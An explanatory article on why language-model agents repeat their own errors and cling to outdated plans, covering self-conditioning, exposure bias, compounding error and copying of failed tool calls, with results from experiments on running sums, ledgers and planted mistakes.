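# Why language-model agents repeat their own errors and keep outdated plans

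## How an agent's own history becomes part of its input

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching a database, and reading the results. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions before it finishes. The model works from a growing text, called the context, which holds its instructions, its past actions and their results. Early actions stay in the context, so they can affect later ones.

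Including an agent's history in its input can lead to two failures. In self-conditioning, a model's error rate rises because its own earlier errors are in the context. In plan anchoring, the model keeps an earlier plan or belief after observations that should have changed it. Both are easy to confuse with more ordinary reasons why long tasks fail: small errors add up over many steps, and models often handle long texts less accurately than short ones.

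### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply contains a request, the harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

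Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, describes a short run. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model runs the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and, once they pass, writes a closing message. When it makes the edit, its context contains the request, the test command, the three failures and the text of both files.

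Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gives the rule in one line. If C(t) is the context at step t, then

C(t+1) = C(t) + (action, observation),

where the plus sign means appending. Almost every agent framework follows this rule literally, according to Gumaan, so the harness copies in the exact words of an action even when the action failed.

Leaving old entries alone also saves money. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. Changing something near the start would prevent that reuse, so, as Bolin explains, the harness records a change of settings in a new message at the end where possible. The main exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a shorter substitute, often a summary, when a conversation approaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

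Developers use "turn" in different ways. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's request and the final message, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip between model and tools. The narrower sense is more useful for counting errors. In that sense, a turn is one reply by the model and may contain several steps, each of which is one unit of work.

### Why past output counts as evidence

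A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}), the probability of token x_i given all the tokens before it. To produce a reply, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Labels in the context separate the user's words from the model's, but the model computes the next token's probabilities from all of them together.

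An agent's past output affects what the model predicts next because the beginning of a document carries information about its author. Andreas demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the remaining third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles and then had it generate its own. Of the generated articles, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. The author's type helps predict the rest of an article, and the network had learned to infer it. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article.

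The same inference applies when the model wrote the earlier text. Andreas imagines a model partway through a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are", which then randomly samples "sentient" as the next token. The model was not already set to make this claim, and another draw would have produced a more ordinary sentence. But a plausible continuation now has to fit an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient.

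For an agent, the argument would be that a history full of careless mistakes is more likely to come from a careless worker than a careful one, and that the most likely continuation of careless work contains more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of this kind for self-conditioning. It is a hypothesis, and there are two reasons to expect the effect to be limited. First, Andreas cautions that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network did. Second, developers train models further after they learn to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this later training as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model can simulate. If that character is firmly established as competent, a stray mistake should have less effect.

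### The baseline: errors that do not influence each other

Long tasks would often fail even if past errors had no influence on later steps. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, where p is below 1, whatever happened before. It then completes all t steps of a task correctly with probability p^t, which falls as t grows (constant-rate compounding).

Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

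H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If the whole task must succeed 50 percent of the time, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and an accuracy of 0.999 gives about 693. When the step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point. If the required success rate rises to 90 percent, the horizon at 0.99 accuracy falls to about ten steps.

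The formula rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues adopt for illustration and drop in their experiments. The first is that accuracy is constant and steps are independent. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. If accuracy falls as the history grows, the true horizon is shorter than the formula predicts. An agent that finds and repairs its mistakes can also finish tasks that would count as failures under the formula.

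Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a flawless run, because it cannot start until the context contains an error. In a 100-step task with a constant error rate of 1 percent, the chance of no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the error rate instead jumps to 5 percent after the first mistake, that chance stays the same, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. The extra errors all occur in runs that have already gone wrong, where the agent needs to recover.

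Sinha and colleagues therefore measure self-conditioning by turn accuracy rather than whole-task success. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model correctly updates the state it had reached, even if that state was already wrong. If a running total should be 80 but stands at 90, and the model adds 5 and reports 95, the update counts as correct even though the total is wrong.

### Exposure bias and the cost of leaving the expert's path

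Well before language-model agents existed, researchers had reason to doubt that a model's accuracy stays constant as it generates text. In standard training, a model predicts each word of a text from the correct words before it. When it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, which may contain errors. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposes mixing a model's own predictions into its training and describes how errors accumulate. An early mistake becomes part of the input and can put the model in a situation that did not occur in training, where it is more likely to make another.

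The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats every moment of a demonstration as a separate example of a situation and the right response to it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this goes wrong because the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. If a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that the expert meets, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

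The limit grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because one wrong move can lead to errors at every later step. A program might learn to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the road. If its chance of making its first wrong move is about ε at each step, the chance that it strays at some point is at most about Tε. The recordings don't show what to do at the edge of the road, so in the worst case the program goes wrong at every remaining step, of which there may be as many as T. Multiplying Tε by T gives a limit of T²ε wrong moves on average. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 wrong moves, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

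Mistake counts of that order do occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same two numbers. The formula matches a yes-or-no sequence in which one error makes every later item wrong until a second error reverses it. The predictor never becomes less reliable in such a sequence, because each prediction, judged against the previous item, is right 99.9 percent of the time throughout. Quadratic growth in mistakes is therefore weak evidence of self-conditioning, since a wrong state that carries forward can also produce it.

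Mistakes do much less damage when the agent can recover from them. Ross and colleagues consider a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations that its own actions create. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterward, the learner's extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

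*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies this theory to language models. The context takes the place of the situation, the next token is the action, and ordinary training on correct text is a form of behavior cloning. The excess error must then lie between Tε and T²ε. In a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the error grew almost quadratically over passages of up to 512 tokens. Contrary evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), in which a model given passages with shuffled words still went on to write fairly good text.

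The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a reference model's, while the shuffling experiment measured the quality of the continuation. Recovering from a mistake is also easier in open-ended prose, where a good sentence can follow a bad one, than for an agent that has deleted the wrong file.

Exposure bias and the inference about authorship both predict that errors lead to more errors, but for nearly opposite reasons. Under exposure bias, the model handles a flawed history badly because it is unfamiliar. Under the authorship account, the history is recognizable as careless work, and the model accurately predicts more of the same. Better prediction should help the model handle unfamiliar histories, but it could also make the model more likely to continue careless work in the same way.

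### Four ways for a long run to go wrong

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the different failures. An agent has to copy 60 customer records from a British company's spreadsheet into a database, one record per turn. On turn 1 it sees the date 03/04/2021 and plans to read all dates with the day first. On turn 12 it mistypes a postcode. On turn 20 it meets the date 04/25/2022, which makes sense only if the month comes first. At the end, several records are wrong.

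| Term | What it would mean in this run | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate compounding | The agent miscopies 1 record in 100, early and late alike. The chance of 60 correct copies is 0.99^60, about 55 percent. | Turn accuracy stays level from start to finish. |
| Long-context decline | The agent copies less accurately on turn 55 because the context has become long. | Accuracy falls even when every earlier entry in the history is correct. |
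| Self-conditioning | The mistyped postcode makes later slips more likely, in any field. | Accuracy is lower than in an equally long run whose history shows the right postcode. |
| Plan anchoring | The agent dismisses 04/25/2022 as a typing error and goes on reading 05/04/2022 as 5 April. | An agent that sees the same dates without the earlier plan reads them with the month first. |

Plan anchoring can happen without a slip. Reading the day first was a sensible guess on turn 1, and the agent may apply it perfectly for the rest of the run. In the resulting errors, the day and month are swapped in ambiguous dates, whereas copying slips can turn up in names, postcodes or telephone numbers. Someone who only counted incorrect records would miss this difference and might blame self-conditioning for errors caused by a plan that the agent should have dropped.

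Long-context decline and self-conditioning are hard to separate by observation, because a history usually collects errors as it grows longer. An experiment can separate them by keeping the length fixed and changing only whether the earlier entries are correct, as Sinha and colleagues do with a running-sum task. Such an edit changes the agent's record of what happened, but not the world, meaning the actual state of the files or databases. If someone corrected the postcode in the agent's history after turn 12, the database would still hold the wrong one, and a later search for that customer by postcode would still fail.

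## Self-conditioning: how past errors raise the rate of later ones

The main evidence for self-conditioning comes from an experiment that Sinha and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A model can fail at a long task because it lacks knowledge or chooses a bad plan. To exclude both causes, Sinha and colleagues chose a task that consists only of looking up numbers and adding them.

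### The running-sum task

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the word's number, adds it to the total and replies with the new total and nothing else. If S(t) is the total after turn t and D(w) is the number paired with that turn's word w, the correct update is

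S(t) = S(t−1) + D(w).

The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task requires and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry out that plan.

Sinha and colleagues ran the task 100 times on each model from Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of openly available models from Alibaba and Google. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it were right about 95.5 percent of the time from the first turn. The turn-by-turn figures show that accuracy instead fell as the runs went on.

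Those figures are for turn accuracy, which does not count a turn as wrong just because the total was already wrong. The words and numbers in this table come from the experiment's sample prompt. The replies are hypothetical, with one mistake on turn 2.

| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | Model's reply | Is the update right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone, 46 | 46 | 46 | Yes |
| 2 | blind, 68 | 114 | 104 | No, because 46 + 68 = 114 |
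| 3 | fault, −19 | 95 | 85 | Yes, because 104 − 19 = 85 |

Turn accuracy here is two out of three. If the model made no more errors, every later update would count as correct, even though every later total would be 10 too low.

So when turn accuracy falls, the model is getting worse at the individual step. Sinha and colleagues also used a wide range of numbers so that a second error would rarely cancel the first.

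### Rewriting the history

The fall in turn accuracy could still be due to long-context decline rather than self-conditioning. Earlier evidence was also ambiguous. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), models continued pieces of existing code. When the code already contained an error of a given type, the continuation was 7 to 200 times as likely, depending on the type, to contain another. But code in which one mistake is likely may well make similar mistakes likely too, so the pattern could arise without the first error causing the second.

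Sinha and colleagues got around the problem by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong, called the induced error rate, and then measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

The design splits the total loss of accuracy into two parts. Let A(1) be accuracy on the first turn, and let A(100, e) be accuracy at turn 100 after a history with induced error rate e. Then

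A(1) − A(100, e) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, e)].

The first bracket measures long-context decline by comparing a fresh start with a long, fully correct history. The second measures self-conditioning by comparing two histories of the same length, one fully correct and one with errors.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even after a fully correct history, and that it fell further each time they raised the induced error rate. The largest models they tested showed almost no long-context decline at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history grew.

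Comparing the same turn of the same task also avoids a confound that Zhao (2026) identified in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao asked two open reasoning models for either a set number of steps or twice as many, and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the difference. A study that compared short tasks with long ones could therefore find a decline that past errors did not cause.

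How much self-conditioning matters in an ordinary run depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is ε₀ after a clean history and rises in a straight line with h, the share of past answers that are wrong:

ε(h) = ε₀ + c·h.

In an ordinary run the model produces its own history, so h drifts toward the point where the rate of new errors equals the share of old ones. Setting ε(h) = h gives

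h = ε₀ / (1 − c), for c below 1.

If ε₀ is 2 percent and c is 0.5, a history of only wrong answers would raise the error rate to 52 percent, but an ordinary run would only drift toward 4 percent. For a model that starts out accurate, the important part of the curve is therefore where few past answers are wrong.

### Where the first errors come from

Sinha and colleagues broke the task into pieces to find out why a model that can add makes a first error. Models were almost perfect, even over many turns, when each turn required only looking up a word's number or only adding two random integers. When they had to keep a running total but received each number directly instead of looking it up in a dictionary, their accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above accuracy on the full task.

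The main difficulty is therefore carrying a changing total from turn to turn, especially while also looking something up. The comparison is weaker evidence about how errors spread. A model that rarely fails at lookup has almost no mistakes in its history, so its near-perfect scores on the simple versions do not show that it would perform as well with a history full of errors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured several abilities within the same run instead of in separate tasks. Qwen3-8B, answering without written reasoning, keeps a ledger of 400 records that arrive one per message. Each record has a four-character code, two integers and a random string. The model answers with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two integers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must instead write the count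 and report a duplicate. Codes reappear after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps. The model's answers, right or wrong, stay in its history.

Serval scored three components separately and calculated a hazard for each, which is the chance of an error at a given step in runs where that component has not yet failed. The results below come from 20 runs on the first of two machines.

| Component | What the model has to do | Error rate per step |
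|---|---|---|
| Counter | Add 1 to the previous count | No errors in 8,000 steps |
| Local processing | Copy the code in capitals and add two integers | Between 0.37 and 0.49 percent in every part of the run |
| Duplicate recognition | Notice whether the code has appeared before | 0.19 percent before step 200, 1.1 percent after |

Results on the second machine were similar. The counter again made no errors, and the error rate for duplicate recognition rose from 0.16 to 1.1 percent. The error rate for local processing looks flat, but the data don't rule out an increase. On the first machine, the rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.3.

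The late rise in duplicate errors resembles self-conditioning, but Serval's figures suggest mostly other causes. The model remained about as good at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 such repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterward. Repeats from 150 or 300 steps back could only occur late in the run, and the model missed 28 of 160 after step 200. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, which happened once before step 200 and 39 times after it, perhaps because it had so many old codes to confuse them with.

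Serval then counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The error rate for duplicates still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but none of them can be due to self-conditioning. So a rising error rate within a run is not enough to diagnose self-conditioning, even when every step is scored fairly.

The model has to carry forward both Serval's counter and Sinha and colleagues' running total, but only the total went wrong. Serval attributes this to the work required on each turn. Updating the total takes a lookup and an addition of two-digit numbers, while the counter only goes up by one, which a model can manage by continuing an obvious pattern.

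The pattern was fragile. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while local processing showed no clear change. A list of the codes seen so far, which might have helped the model, also broke the counter in all 20 runs. A list of unrelated codes in the same layout broke it in 19 of 20 half-length runs.

### A wrong value carried forward

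Once the counter failed, it rarely recovered. On the second machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count when irrelevant text preceded each message. Those wrong counts could come from thousands of separate errors, or from a few errors that the model carried through hundreds of later lines.

Serval planted a single error to test what happens afterward. Around step 100, in 20 runs without any added text, Serval changed the counter in the model's latest line to 10 more than the true value and let the run continue. In all 20, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, each later message came with a short reminder of the last valid count. All of these runs returned to the true count within two steps, usually after one.

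If the count should have been 101, 102, 103, the model was writing 111, 112, 113. Each update is correct even though every line is wrong, because the model adds one to the previous number. By turn accuracy, the model made no further errors. It followed the instructions by continuing from the number in its history, just as the model in the three-turn example continued from 104.

Self-conditioning would instead make the model skip or repeat numbers more often than before, changing the gap between the written count and the true one from 10 to 9 or 12. No such change appeared in these 20 runs. There could still be a small effect, since the induced error rate was low, at about one wrong line in a hundred, and adding one is a very easy step.

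The two problems also call for different repairs. A carried error is a single wrong value, and correcting it should fix everything that follows. Under self-conditioning, the older mistakes remain in the context, so correcting the latest total would still leave the model more likely to make new ones. Someone who confused the two problems might keep correcting the total while the error rate stayed high, or clear a long history when only one number needed changing.

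Even a carried error can be hard to correct. In a further experiment over 200 steps, Serval again put irrelevant text before each message and compared several ways of helping the model.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| The correct count before every message | 0 of 20 |

Serval also tried giving the correct count only once, right after the first error. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, 4 returned to the true count and kept it, 4 returned to it but later went wrong again, and 5 never returned to it. In another, the recovery lasted only a few steps, and in the last, the error came too late to judge whether the model recovered. When the reminder had no effect, the model continued from the wrong number it had written. The reminders were always right because the experimenter's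 program had the true count. An agent at work would have to get it from some other reliable source.

### Objections to the planted histories

Sinha and colleagues' conclusion depends on artificial histories, whose wrong answers may differ from the ones a model would produce. A model's own errors might be small, such as a total that is off by 10, while an artificial answer could be wildly wrong. If only one kind of error affects later accuracy, the test could overstate or understate self-conditioning.

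Mistakes that a model would be unlikely to make itself can still lower its accuracy. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, added wrong answers to a conversation as though the model had given them, then asked the same question again. In multiple-choice tests they picked the wrong answers at random, which meant that many were answers the model would have been unlikely to choose. Accuracy fell in the three small open models used for this test, by 10 to 42 percent after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five.

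Much of this damage came from repetition, however. Nam and colleagues looked at the wrong answers that seven models gave to difficult science questions after ten planted mistakes. In every model, at least 75 percent of these wrong answers matched the planted answer. Each question had four options, so a random choice among the three wrong ones would match about a third of the time. Repeating an answer because it is already in the conversation is a different process from making a new error.

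Nam and colleagues expect a model's own errors to have a stronger effect than planted ones, because the model is already inclined to make them. Their training results also suggest that the two kinds are not interchangeable. Training models on conversations with planted mistakes raised accuracy after such mistakes by an average of 43 percent compared with ordinary training, but it did not reliably help the models improve on their own wrong answers over several attempts. One likely reason, they say, is that a question a model gets wrong by itself may be too hard for it. This difficulty hardly arises in the running-sum task, where models can do each operation almost perfectly. The planted histories are good evidence that past errors can cause later ones, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is when the errors are the model's own.

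A second objection is that a history full of false sums looks strange, and the strangeness itself might cause the later errors. The fact that someone else wrote the answers can't alone explain the difference, because models did much better with a fully correct artificial history than with a flawed one in the same format.

It is harder to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of how unusual they make the history look. When every past answer is wrong, the history no longer looks like addition, and a model might reasonably infer that the task follows some other rule. Sinha and colleagues would count this as part of the explanation, since they compare self-conditioning to in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) and suggest that the model treats its own mistakes as examples to follow. But an ordinary run rarely produces so many errors that the history looks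 like a different task, so for practical purposes the fall in accuracy at low induced error rates is better evidence than a collapse at high ones.

Sinha and colleagues raise a version of this objection for models that write out their reasoning before each answer. If an experimenter changes only the final answer, the history contains correct reasoning followed by a total that contradicts it. The model might then learn to distrust its reasoning, and the test would measure how it handles contradictions. They therefore used a program to generate reasoning with errors that matched the wrong answers, and accuracy in Gemma3 models still fell as the induced error rate rose. They do not consider this a full solution, because the reasoning can go wrong in the lookup or in the addition, and a proper test would have to control the type, frequency and position of the errors. So they limit their main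 analysis to models that answer directly and to thinking models, whose earlier reasoning does not stay in the context.

Sinha and colleagues also found, without relying on planted answers, that accuracy improved when a model could see only its most recent turns. This would be expected if the model's own older mistakes had been lowering its accuracy, but a shorter context could also have helped for other reasons.

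A smaller problem with the scoring is that turn accuracy counts corrections as errors. If the model in the three-turn example noticed its mistake and replied 95, the true total, on turn 3, turn accuracy would mark the reply wrong because 104 − 19 is not 95. A history with more errors offers more chances for such corrections, so they could account for some of the measured decline. A model that answers directly could not plausibly recalculate the whole total at turn 100, because it would have to add a hundred numbers at once. In a separate test, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one reply without written reasoning. Correcting a mistake from the last turn or two would be easier, and the experiment does not rule that out.

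A reply without a valid number in the right place counts as wrong, so some apparent arithmetic errors could also be format errors. Sinha and colleagues found that format errors made up about a tenth of replies or less for most models. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, which often wrote out a calculation such as 39 + 51 = 90 where only the total belonged. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, made little difference to the overall trends.

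### From sums to harder problems

A running sum is a convenient test of self-conditioning because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary, not its older answers. A coding agent has to remember which files it changed an hour ago and why. It can also learn of a mistake from a failed test or an error message, whereas nothing in the running-sum task contradicts a wrong total. Self-conditioning could therefore be worse for a coding agent, because it cannot ignore its history, or milder, because it has a chance to notice its mistakes.

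Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks. Real tasks allow many possible actions and often several correct plans, so an agent that departs from the given plan may still be right. The researchers defend the simple task because its errors can be counted. When they went through annotated failures from three benchmarks of realistic agent tasks, they found that people can disagree about whether a given step was a mistake. This disagreement makes it hard to set or measure an induced error rate.

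Experiments with planted mistakes in mathematics and programming use harder problems whose answers are still easy to check. Nam and colleagues tested three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers in the models' earlier turns lowered accuracy on problems about geometric shapes by an average of 37 percent. On programming problems, five earlier turns with a faulty solution lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percent. The model had failed all of these programming problems at its first attempt, so the 36 percent figure applies to tasks near the limit of its ability.

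Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. In tests of open models, Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a model solved a question on its own and how often it solved the question after seeing wrong answers. After seeing wrong answers, models failed some questions that they could reliably answer on their own.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a similar effect across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent. They also compared old and new solutions by representing each as a tree and counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, and found that errors in the new solutions resembled the earlier ones in structure. In the running-sum task, a past mistake made the model less reliable at a new calculation. In these reasoning tasks, the model faces a problem that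 the context already shows it failing to solve, and the earlier attempt also influences what kind of mistake it makes next.

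## Why a failed action gets repeated: copying against reading the error

The clearest case of one error leading to another is an exact repeat. For example, an agent calls a tool with the wrong argument name, gets an error message, and makes the same call again. The message should prevent this, since it often names the faulty argument. But developers see such repeats often enough to build loop detectors and step limits into their agent software.

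### Three possible mechanisms

A failed call in the history could affect the agent's next action through three mechanisms. The simplest is copying. Language models tend to reproduce text already in their context, and the harness has just put the failed call there word for word.

Another possible explanation is that the model infers from past errors that a careless author wrote the text, and so predicts more errors. This explains the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues more naturally than copying does, because each turn requires a new total.

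The model may also treat the record as a true account of what has happened. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in which the agent uses its history to work out what remains to be done. Such an agent would skip a step that the history shows as complete, and it might redo a step that someone had deleted from it.

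The mechanisms can operate together, but they make different predictions about a failed call.

| Mechanism | The history shows the call and its error message | The history notes a failure but omits the call | The harness deletes the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same call becomes more likely, whatever the message says | The increase disappears | The increase disappears |
| Inference about the author | Mistakes of all kinds become more likely | Mistakes remain more likely | The increase disappears |
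| Trust in the record | The same call becomes less likely | The same call becomes less likely if the note identifies the problem | The agent may try the call again, because nothing shows that it failed |

### Copying inside a language model

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies a part of the network that can copy, called an induction head. It is a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the context contains the sequence A B and the model has just written A again, the head makes B more likely.

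Suppose an agent's history contains the call `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which failed because the argument should be `name`. When the model begins a new call with `find_contact(`, an induction head would favor `contact_name` because it came next in the failed call. Each copied token also lengthens the match with the old call.

Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strong for small, simplified models but mostly correlational for larger ones. Some heads have the opposite effect. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small version of GPT-2 that lowers the probability of certain tokens that have already appeared.

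Copying can also reinforce itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the more often a sentence has appeared in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again. Ordinary text rarely contains a warning against the repeated sentence, but in an agent's history an error message follows the failed call, and that message might outweigh the tendency to copy.

### Measuring the effect of a failed call

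Gumaan tested this in six models trained to follow instructions, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts, writing files and scheduling meetings. Three of them also repaired short Python programs, using real error messages from the Python interpreter.

Each test item shows a task at one moment, with the instructions, the goal, any successful earlier steps, a wrong call and the resulting error message. Gumaan created the wrong calls by altering correct ones, for example by misspelling a tool's name or leaving out an argument. Every model therefore faced the same mistakes, though not necessarily ones it would have made itself.

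The main measure is corrective gain, the amount by which recording a failure lowers the log-probability of the failed call. If C is the context before the attempt and a is the failed call, then

G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C + a + error message).

A positive gain means the model has become less likely to repeat the call, as harness designers would hope, and a negative gain means it has become more likely to. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. An increase of one nat in a log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

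Gumaan then split the change into two parts by adding a context in which the tool gives a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The copying term is the effect of having the call in the history with this reply:

copying term = log p(a | C + a + neutral reply) − log p(a | C).

The meaning term is the effect of replacing the neutral reply with the error message:

meaning term = log p(a | C + a + error message) − log p(a | C + a + neutral reply).

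The log-probability of the call with the neutral reply cancels when the two terms are added, so their sum is −G.

One item uses the call to find Dana Bergmann. Gumaan computed the probability of the version with `contact_name` before the attempt, after the attempt with the neutral reply, and after the attempt with the error message. The study reports only averages across items. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, adding a failed call with the neutral reply raised that call's log-probability by 11.67 nats on average. Replacing the neutral reply with the error message raised it by another 2.24, so the gain was −(11.67 + 2.24) = −13.91 nats.

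An increase of 13.91 nats makes the complete call about a million times as likely. The call was extremely unlikely to begin with, and the increase is spread over many tokens. It averages 0.71 nats per token, which roughly doubles each token's probability.

### The call outweighs the message

The average gain was negative in all six models, and at least 90 percent of items in each model had a negative gain. The average was −17.38 nats for tool calls and −73.55 nats for program repair, mostly because programs are much longer than tool calls. Per token, the effect was about one nat in both tasks.

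Gumaan also compared four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, exact repeats rose from 0 to 19 percent of items.

That 19 percent comes almost entirely from one family of models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call on 43, 41 and 27 percent of items, while Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it on 3 percent and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. But even in the two models that never repeated the call exactly, its share of the probability rose from less than 0.01 to between 0.25 and 0.30.

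Copying accounted for 83 percent of the total effect for tool calls. The error message accounted for the rest, and it also made a repeat more likely. Gumaan attributes this to error messages often naming the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the message could help a little. For SmolLM2-360M, having the failed program in the history raised that program's log-probability by 71.02 nats, and the interpreter's error message lowered it by 0.67 nats.

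Trust in the record can't explain these results. When the tool falsely reported that the wrong call had succeeded, the models still became more likely to repeat it, by 11 to 24 nats. An agent that believed the report would have had no reason to repeat the call.

The correct call became more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call gained far more, and the difference between the two moved 13.12 nats toward the failed call. This counts against the further objection that copying might raise the probability of every similar call, including the correct one, and so leave the agent's choice unchanged.

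Gumaan tested which features of the history mattered by rewriting the record of the failure in several ways for two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives the average change from the usual record, which contains the failed call and its error message.

| Change to the record | Change in log-probability of a repeat, in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error message | −0.28, not clearly different from zero |
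| Expand the message with a hint about the correct call | −0.20, not clearly different from zero |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07, not clearly different from zero |
| Quote the failed call inside the error message | +0.71 |
| Show the same call failing twice | +3.33 |
| Show the same call failing three times | +4.03 |
| Put the failure before the successful steps | −0.88 |
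| Show a different wrong call failing | −13.71 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | −16.37 |
| Replace the call with only "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 |

The wording of the error message made almost no difference, while a second copy of the failed call increased the chance of a repeat. This is what we would expect if the model were copying, and it is evidence against the idea that exact repeats happen mainly because the model infers that the author is error-prone. A different wrong call, or a bare note that an attempt had failed, should still suggest an error-prone author, but replacing the original call with either one removed most of the effect. A bare note could still make new kinds of mistake more likely, but this measurement would not show that because it tracks only the probability of one particular wrong call.

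The evidence for copying comes from how these models' predictions changed, so it doesn't identify which part of the network was responsible. Gumaan did not look for induction heads in them.

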